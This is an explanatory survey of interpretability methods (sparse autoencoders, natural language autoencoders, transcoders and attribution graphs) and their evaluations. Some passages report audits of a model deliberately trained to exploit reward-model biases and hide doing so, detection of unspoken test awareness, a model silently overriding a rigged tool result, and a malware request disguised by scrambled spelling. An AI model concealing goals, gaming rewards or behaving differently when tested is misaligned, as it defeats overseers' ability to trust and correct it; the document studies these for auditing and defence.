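Average scores for a whole dictionary give little information about any one latent. In July 2026, Bal published an audit that checks individual latents, first for a geometric match and then by intervention. The audit mainly covers the toy model that Bal also used to test recovery, where the ground truth is known.

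The audit starts with the latent that best matches each feature, using the same recovery standard as before (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, ignoring sign). It then presents the feature on its own 500 times and records how often the latent fires. Next it sets the latent to zero and calculates the "ablation specificity", which is the drop in that feature's output divided by the average change in all the others. If the feature's output falls by 0.5 and the others change by an average of 0.005, the specificity is 100. Finally, it forces the latent on when the feature is absent and calculates the same kind of ratio.

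In a good SAE with four active latents, all 22 features counted as recovered, and the median ablation specificity was about 134. Yet two of the matched latents never fired for their features, despite cosine similarities above 0.999. In a deliberately poor SAE with 13 active latents, three of the 18 recovered features also had matched latents that never fired for them.

Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure for the poor SAE, up to 77%, but this is misleading because it mostly shows that bad matches fail causal tests. The figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched latents never fired, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as similar enough to its feature to count as recovered.

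The five failures in the later run all have the same cause. The toy model stores some features as opposite pairs, such as features 1 and 8, and a single latent lies along the axis those two share. The latent fires whenever feature 1 is present but never for feature 8, because latents can't be negative. The audit ignores sign, so it counts the latent as a match for both features. Although the latent can't be used to detect feature 8, it works well for steering towards it. Forcing the latent to a negative value turns feature 8 on, with a specificity of 310.

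I think this failure is less serious than a perfect match with no effect would suggest. The SAE can't rebuild feature 8 from a latent that stays at zero, so it must either rebuild the feature badly or use another latent, which the audit would miss because it assigns only one latent to each feature. Keeping the sign when matching would reveal the problem before any intervention. Still, anyone who wants to monitor a model needs to check that a latent fires when it should, which can't be determined from its decoder direction.

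Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. Each concept's direction was the difference between the average activations on eight prompts about it and eight about other things. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to their direction, and one of those latents never fired on its concept. The median ablation specificity was 1.6, so removing a typical matched latent affected its own concept only a little more than the others. Seven latents are too few to estimate a rate. Directions based on so few prompts are also noisy, so the poor matches may not be due to the SAE.

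### Known concepts and simpler methods

A latent with a causal effect may still be less useful than a simpler tool. The usual alternative for detecting a concept is a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations with labelled examples. SAEs did poorly in several comparisons in 2025.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers based on latents with ordinary ones on more than a hundred datasets. They chose conditions in which ready-made concepts should help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The latent-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but when the team added them to a set of standard methods and picked the most promising method for each dataset, the results did not consistently improve.

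AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests concept detection and steering in two Gemma 2 models. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. One of the simplest methods, taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept, was among the best for detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

Some of the trouble with steering may come from how latents are chosen. A latent's label usually describes when it fires, which can differ from what it does to the output. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that a latent's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model, so one could choose latents by their connections instead of their labels.

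SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, mainly compares SAEs with one another. It runs more than 200 of them through eight kinds of test, including the probing and causal tests that Korznikov and colleagues used. According to Bal's summary, better scores on the usual proxy measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. This weakens the case for the many designs whose main advantage is better reconstruction at a given sparsity.

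Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task with an obvious use. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. A probe limited to a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe using around 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

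One reason to expect such results is that a linear probe trained on labelled examples can use any direction in activation space, while a probe on a few latents must rely on directions that the SAE learned without labels. The latent probe also misses information that the dictionary omits or absorbs into other latents.

After these results, the DeepMind team cut back its basic research on SAEs. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith and seven colleagues, described a wider change in the team's work, from ambitious reverse-engineering of whole models to choosing specific safety problems and measuring progress on them empirically.

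### Looking for unknown concepts

Defenders of dictionaries accept much of this. A supervised method will probably do better once someone knows what to look for and has examples of it. But a dictionary needs no labels, so researchers can use it to find hypotheses that nobody had thought of, then test them by other means. On this view a dictionary is a bit like a clustering algorithm, whose groups are often useful without being the only correct ones.

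For an auditing exercise in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about a study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. One of the harmless biases was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, and SAEs were among their tools.

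Later, Bricken and others gave the task to AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. This result considerably weakens the evidence for SAEs, because the successful SAE may have mainly helped the agents search the training data for suspicious passages.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They also tested an SAE that they had trained only on general text. The SAE had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. Giving the agents the SAE didn't reliably help, whatever other tools they had.

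This result counts against the defenders of dictionaries, who say the purpose of dictionaries is to find unknown concepts. However, the test involves only one model and one hidden objective, and a concept that is rare in the dictionary's training data is a particularly hard case.

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, latents confirmed a hypothesis that had come from another method. The model sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one test, the auditors rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The other method had suggested that the model was working out the answer in advance. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

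### Explanations in text instead of latents

The hypothesis came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. An NLA describes an activation vector h in ordinary prose instead of as a list of latents. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

z = V(h)

ĥ = R(z)

The verbaliser V receives the vector h in place of a word's embedding and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R receives only z and outputs ĥ, an estimate of h. Both are trained to reduce |h − ĥ|², much like an SAE. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions.

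Untrained copies write nonsense when given an activation vector, so the team first fine-tuned them on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the NLAs explained about 30 to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80%.

The objective does not require the explanation to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To check, the team paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

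In the auditing exercise, agents could find the hidden objective with only an NLA and the ability to talk to the model. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents, even though its own training data did not include them. The SAE lacked this advantage. A real auditor could also make such a copy, so the comparison is reasonable for choosing a tool, but it is less informative about whether text or latents describe an activation better.

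NLAs have also helped diagnose problems that researchers had not planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the explanations long before the model wrote anything in it, which suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker. This clue helped the team find faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

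Another use is to detect when a model treats a conversation as a test without saying so. The team examined 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware of testing if any explanation referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses met this criterion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, no response openly mentioned being tested. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, so a rate only slightly above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. Still, the rates moved in the expected direction when the team steered the model or made the prompts more realistic.

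The main drawback is reliability. Unlike an SAE's encoder, which is a simple function of the activation, a verbaliser is a full language model that can invent plausible details. For a passage about Korean history, the NLA's explanation included a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they described general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several tokens. Removing true claims from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The team tested these errors only for claims about the input text, and claims about what a model believes are much harder to check.

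NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Each activation requires hundreds of tokens of explanation, so explaining the activation at every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, whereas an SAE needs only a small calculation per token. An explanation also doesn't show which part of the vector led to which claim, or how one layer's representation produces the next, so researchers who want to trace a circuit still need units with weights between them.

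Research on dictionaries continues at Anthropic, where fellows presented preliminary work on "turn-averaged" SAEs in June 2026, but the interpretability team's main goal has changed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, the purpose dictionaries were meant to serve. Over the past year it had turned to work that could help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less.

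## Tracing circuits through MLP layers

A circuit consists of units and the connections between them. Dictionaries provide units that are easier to interpret than neurons. Path expansion, the method used in 2021, could not provide the connections through MLP layers, because no path through an MLP layer has a separate contribution. Researchers first estimated these connections by experimenting on the model. Later, they trained dictionaries to replace the MLP layer, which let them calculate the connections from fixed weights.

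### Latents as the nodes of a circuit

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Pythia 70M. An SAE's reconstruction and its error add up to the original activation vector, so the latents and errors can be treated as nodes in the computation without changing the model's output.

To find the nodes that matter for a behaviour, the team compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They chose a score m, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in m when the model reads the first input but the node takes its value from the second. Measuring this exactly would require a separate run for every node, so the team estimated it from the gradient:

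effect ≈ (∂m/∂a)(a_second − a_first)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. It was too low for some nodes in the earliest layers, so the team used gradients at ten points between the two values instead. They kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold and estimated the edges between them in a similar way.

The resulting circuits were small. On four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison slightly overstates the latents' advantage, because some of the 100 nodes are error nodes, each of which is a whole vector. When the team removed the residual-stream errors, performance fell severely.

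One circuit handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some latents detect the number of the main noun and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the intervening clause and bring the number information there. The team used a high threshold to keep the labelling manageable, and the 86 remaining nodes explained only 21% of the performance.

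The team also used a circuit to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They had trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely heavily on gender. They examined the 67 latents in its circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 62% to 88%. Further training on the original biased data raised it to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

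The MLP layer between two dictionaries remains opaque in this method. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are latents before the layer, and a latent after the layer depends on the neuron's output. When a = 0.5, a small change in a has no effect if b = 0, because the neuron is off, but passes through in full if b = 1. The gradient with respect to a is 0 on one input and 1 on the other, so the average of 0.5 is wrong for both. A real latent usually affects many neurons, each with its own threshold. An experiment may therefore show that a latent for Polish surnames activated a later latent in one sentence, but it can't show whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether Polish surnames always do.

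### Replacing the layer with a transcoder

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this problem by changing what the dictionary has to predict. An SAE reconstructs its own input. A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input x and predicts the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

TC(x) = W_d z + b_d

Training minimises

L = |MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ_i z_i

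The transcoder has the same form as the layer it replaces, but it is much wider and only a few of its units are active at a time.

When latent i in an early transcoder has activation z_i, it adds z_i d_i to the residual stream, where d_i is its decoder vector. Latent j in a later transcoder takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector e_j. The direct contribution of i to j's input is therefore

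z_i (d_i · e_j)

The dot product is a virtual weight, like those between attention heads, and is fixed for every input after training. If it is 0.5 and latent i has an activation of 4, latent i contributes 2, whatever else the text contains. The nonlinearity still applies, but to each latent separately, so a researcher only has to add up a latent's inputs and check whether the total is above zero.

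The same reasoning extends to attention. If a head attends from position t to position s with weight A_ts, latent i at s contributes A_ts z_i (e_jᵀ W_OV d_i) to latent j at t. Only A_ts and z_i depend on the text. Multiplying a latent's encoder vector by the embedding matrix also shows which tokens activate it directly. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", all surname endings, mostly Polish.

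To avoid bias when testing the method, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to infer what some latents respond to without reading the text that activates them. They traced one latent back to a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside academic citations, and activating examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" confirmed this.

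Changing the training target seems to sacrifice little accuracy or interpretability. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active latents, although the team had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. In a blind comparison, the team judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar result for the image generator FLUX.1, with transcoders doing as well as SAEs or slightly better in all six comparisons.

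Dunefsky and colleagues also studied a circuit that other researchers had analyzed neuron by neuron. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37, and it relies heavily on a late MLP layer to do so. A handful of transcoder latents recovered most of the performance, while matching them took many more neurons. The latents activate when the starting year falls in a certain range, and they promote the years that follow. But even the full transcoder did worse than the original layer, and adding the 24th latent on the team's list sharply worsened the results because it promoted all years about equally.

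### From one layer to a whole model

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied the idea to every MLP layer of a model at once. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a^k is the list of latent activations at layer k, the prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ is

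ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_d^{k→ℓ} a^k

Each latent has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off for strongly active latents, so it approximates the number of active latents better than an L1 penalty does.

Cross-layer latents shorten the circuits. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders at each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents activating other Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with latents in the first layer. On a single prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path from the text to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer design and 3.7 with separate transcoders. But in the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing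 one another from layer to layer, and if the original model does this too, the shorter circuit misdescribes it.

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the predictions ŷ gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. For an 18-layer research model and a dictionary of 10 million latents, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team excluded prompts the original got wrong and easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident. They also trained a dictionary of 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. This dictionary used about 235 latents per token and had a normalised error of about 22%, roughly twice that of the smaller model's dictionary.

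A replacement model that matches the original model's output half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the team builds a "local" replacement model for each prompt.

- At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one. This difference becomes an error node, which can influence later latents but has no inputs and no interpretation.
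- They record the attention patterns from the original model's run and hold them fixed.
- They also fix the denominators in the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual vector before each layer reads it.

On that prompt, the local model now gives exactly the original's output. The match is guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the two work in the same way. But the only nonlinearity left is each latent's own activation threshold, and this makes it possible to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's token embeddings, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from node s to node t is

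a_s w_st

where a_s is the activation of s. The weight w_st adds up every fixed path from s to t, both straight through the residual stream and through one or more attention heads. A latent's incoming edges, together with any constant terms, add up to the input that it compares with its threshold. This is the path expansion of 2021 again, with latents added to the tokens, though it holds for only one prompt at a time.

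Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from latents that promote that word and 40% directly from latents for Texas. If the Texas latents also supply half the input to the latents that promote "Austin", their total influence on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The team keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then trims the remaining edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A researcher then reads examples of text that activate each remaining latent and groups similar latents into supernodes. The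 team also tried automatic methods for this step, but none worked well enough.

The last step is to change some latents' contributions inside the original model and compare the results with the graph. The team alters the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, then runs the remaining layers with attention patterns still frozen. Effects up to the chosen layer match the graph automatically because they follow from the same dot products, so only later effects, especially on the model's answer, can be evidence for or against the graph.

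### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could identify Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, since the two often appear together.

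In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Separately, latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital groups both activate latents that promote "Austin", and both also raise its score directly. Positive edges also run straight from Dallas to Austin, so the memorised shortcut exists alongside the two-step route.

To check the two-step route, the team suppressed each group by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas latents and those for saying "Austin", but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the latents for naming a capital but left the Texas latents largely unchanged. When the team suppressed the latents for naming a capital, the model's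 answer was no longer a capital.

Then they tried substituting another state for Texas. They ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which gave them a group of California latents. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The substitution also worked for some places that aren't American states, though it sometimes required stronger activations.

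The Sacramento result is the best evidence, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't produce the capital of California. It shows that later layers can use the identity of a state to choose a capital, and the suppression of the Dallas group shows where that identity normally comes from. The experiments don't determine how much of the original answer came through the state and how much came from the memorised link. The group labels are also rough. One of the "Texas" latents responds specifically to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question.

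### Addition and rhyme

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph splits into parallel routes. On one route, latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a latent for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. On another, latents for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a sum of about 92. Together, the two routes select 95.

The latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. A latent's input is a weighted sum, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the latent fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So no latent can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers.

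Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 while keeping the tens digit. But suppressing those for "ends in 9" gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. The interventions are therefore better evidence for the division into routes than for any exact account of the arithmetic.

The same table entry also fires in text that contains no sum, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The next token there is the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this latent with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. When they asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as taught in schools, which doesn't match the graph.

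In another case, Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The team could change the final word by suppressing these latents and adding latents for "green", but only at the line break. They found latents for a planned word in about half the poems they examined. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) later used transcoder graphs to study this kind of planning in models of different sizes.

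These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained only a small part of what the model was doing. When a user hid a request for malware by scrambling its spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse. Split latents also make tracing harder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no latent was active on all of them. The graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when the model gave an answer because something switched a latent off. For example, familiar names suppress Claude's latents for being unable to answer a question, and the team had to compare prompts about known and unknown people to find these latents.

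### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information moves from one position to another, but not why the model moved it, because the fixed attention patterns preserve the effect of the OV circuits and leave the QK circuits unexplained. Sometimes the graph therefore omits the most important part of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally", as any model with induction heads would. The graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The 2021 analysis of small attention-only models could explain more. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which the omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

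The remedy is to expand the attention score in the same way as everything else. Before the softmax, a head's score for a query position with residual vector x and a key position with residual vector y is xᵀ W_QK y. If latents with strengths f_i and directions d_i make up x, and latents with strengths g_j and directions d_j make up y, then

score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms for biases and errors

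Each term pairs one query-side latent with one key-side latent. With 100 active latents on each side, each head has 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest. The 2021 tables of token pairs were a special case in which tokens were the only features.

Tracing a circuit also requires knowing which attention heads each edge in the graph runs through, and between distant layers there are too many possible routes. If each layer has ten heads, a signal has eleven ways past it, counting the residual stream, so five layers allow 161,051 routes. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge spans more than one layer, and calculated how much of each edge every head carries. But SAEs don't replace the MLP layers as transcoders do, so the steps through those layers are no longer linear,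 which is the problem transcoders had solved. The team had also tried designs that keep the transcoders, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

Kamath and colleagues used this method to explain why Claude attends back to "Sally". The heads responsible respond to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

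A multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended and gave 1945 as option B. The original graph showed only that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the question. The new analysis found attention heads that attend to tokens where a latent for "correct answer" is active. Suppressing this latent on option B and adding it to another option shifted the model's answer. The team couldn't establish how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

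When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another set attends if they don't. This was the most surprising case. The team expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow", but found no clear sign of this. Replacing "yellow" latents with "red" ones on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

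Scores still don't fully explain attention. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token because the other tokens' scores are low. The method doesn't automatically identify the pairs responsible for this.

### Heads that share their work

Analyzing attention heads one at a time assumes that each head is a meaningful unit, an assumption that may be as wrong for heads as it is for neurons. A model may have more information-moving tasks than heads, in which case it could spread each task over several heads and use each head for several tasks. Researchers call this attention superposition. Where it occurs, a single head's QK circuit would mix unrelated tasks and contain only part of each.

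The Sally example shows that several heads can do the same job. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to change the outcome, partly because later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. Neither number demonstrates superposition, because a model with plenty of heads could also have redundant ones. Demonstrating superposition would require finding the same heads doing unrelated jobs in other text and showing that there are more jobs than heads.

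Researchers writing in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, designed the multitoken transcoder, a dictionary that doesn't depend on individual attention heads. Each latent has its own weighted combination of the attention patterns in a layer, which determines how the latent moves between positions. A task that the model spreads over five heads can then appear as one latent.

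*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes a different approach to the same scores. It searches a head's query-key space for subspaces of a few dimensions with clear meanings, such as the category a word belongs to. Since the score is linear in the query, each subspace contributes a definite share of it. The method found such subspaces in versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Anthropic's researchers also used pairs of latents in a 2026 study, reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, of a "fuzzy" induction head that works on rhymes. The head attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head matches an earlier copy of the same token, but the leading pair of latents for this head involves an "ea" sound at the end of a line.

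### Wider use of the graphs

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for building attribution graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The website Neuronpedia hosts the graphs and a joint account of replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and the site's developer, Decode.

Training the dictionary takes the most resources. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for this training. People also spend time sorting latents into groups, a step that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate.

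*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) leaves a base model's MLP layers in place and adds sparse latents only for what further training changed. The resulting graph shows how a reasoning model's computation differs from the base model's. Its edges run through the base model's MLP layers, so they are not fixed virtual weights like those between transcoder latents.

### Whether the graph describes the original model

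*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the Dallas graph as an example to argue that an attribution graph explains the substitute model first, and the original only if the substitute is faithful. The usual test of faithfulness compares the two models' outputs, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

The objection is correct about the graph alone. It has less force against the Dallas case as a whole, since the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. Training also requires the transcoder to match the MLP output at every layer, not just the final answer, which rules out many, but not all, alternative mechanisms. It remains uncertain how far one can trust the many untested edges.

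Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's influence scores on the 18-layer model by removing latents one at a time on 20 prompts and recording the effect on later latents. The effect sizes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores, so the graph is a good but inexact guide to which connections matter.

The second test applied the same disturbance to the original model and the local replacement. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries did not help and were slightly worse on some measures. This suggests that a graph's short links are more reliable than its long chains, which is a weakness in a method meant to trace computations from beginning to end.

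The interventions can confirm that a group of latents influences an answer in the predicted direction, but they are too coarse to confirm the strength of individual edges. The team usually changed whole groups of latents and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. To change an answer, they often had to push latents to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero had too little effect.

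*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for a stricter standard. It distinguishes reconstruction, how closely a transcoder's output matches the MLP layer's, from replacement, how well the whole substitute model reproduces the original's predictions without error nodes to correct it. A graph can score well on reconstruction while its error nodes supply what the latents miss. On replacement, the best substitute for Anthropic's research model matched its top prediction 50% of the time. The study also compares transcoders with a simpler substitute, the MLP layer's own neurons made sparse, and concludes that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise".

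## Reading circuits from the weights

An attribution graph describes what a model did on one prompt. The Dallas graph shows that latents for Texas help produce "Austin", but it doesn't show what else can activate those latents or what they do in other text. To answer these questions, researchers need a global description, one that holds for every input.

The virtual weight between two transcoder latents is a fixed dot product, the same for every text, so listing all the virtual weights that lead into a latent can show what activates it. This worked for the latent that Dunefsky and colleagues traced to Polish surname endings, but in many cases the list also includes large weights that make no sense. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that Anthropic's researchers turned to single-prompt graphs mainly to avoid these weights.

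### Why correct features can have misleading connections

Even if a dictionary contained exactly the right features, their connections would still have to pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. In a stream with 4,000 dimensions, the dot product of two unrelated unit vectors is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. If a latent has a million unrelated latents upstream, about 800 of them will have a virtual weight above 0.05 by chance, and a real connection of 0.05 could not be distinguished from these by its weight alone.

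This does little harm on a single prompt, because most of the million latents are inactive and contribute nothing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found many virtual weights between latents that were never active together in millions of tokens. A global list includes all of these weights.

To study such interference weights, Olah and colleagues returned to the 2022 storage model, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). One can also read this model as a circuit that should copy each feature to its own output. The ideal connections would be 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, the actual connections U = WᵀW can't have this form. If every diagonal entry is 1, the squared entries of U must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal accounts for 100, so the squares of the 9,900 entries that should be zero add up to at least 400, which means those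 entries have a typical size of at least 0.2.

When the team trained two copies from different random seeds, the copying weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the logit weights of their two one-layer transformers, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

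In this toy model one could discard the small weights, but in the real transformer some interference weights were as large as useful ones. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a harder target, y = ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix and the model must pass 128 features through 16 dimensions.

One definition of an interference weight compares each observed weight with the ideal weight the model would have without the bottleneck, and counts the difference as interference. Another sets the weight to zero and counts it as interference if the loss doesn't rise. If the ideal weight is 0.5 and the observed weight is 0.8, the first definition counts 0.3 as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as real if removing it raises the loss.

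Both definitions take a lot of compute to apply. Ten million latents have 10¹⁴ possible connections, and the second definition requires a separate test of each. The team therefore tried substitutes that need less compute, such as a weight's size, how often it has an effect, and its average contribution to the target latent. These looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they preserved than by how many real weights they found.

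*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later trained a method to rank the weights of the harder toy model. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so some of the discarded weights had been increasing the loss. A different method was best at identifying the non-zero entries of A, which is consistent with the point that the two definitions can give different results.

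Safety researchers who study adversarial attacks can't ignore interference weights, because these are real connections and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably mostly set them aside, but they say they are not fully convinced.

### A transformer with every virtual weight written out

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) identified interference weights in a transformer trained on text. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are plain matrix products. A transcoder with 4,096 latents replaces the MLP layer, and a separate term corrects the transcoder's error so the outputs match the original model's exactly.

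The rewritten model has 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) and 4,096 output logits. Six families of virtual weights connect the inputs, latents and logits.

| Family | Approximate number of weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 21 million |
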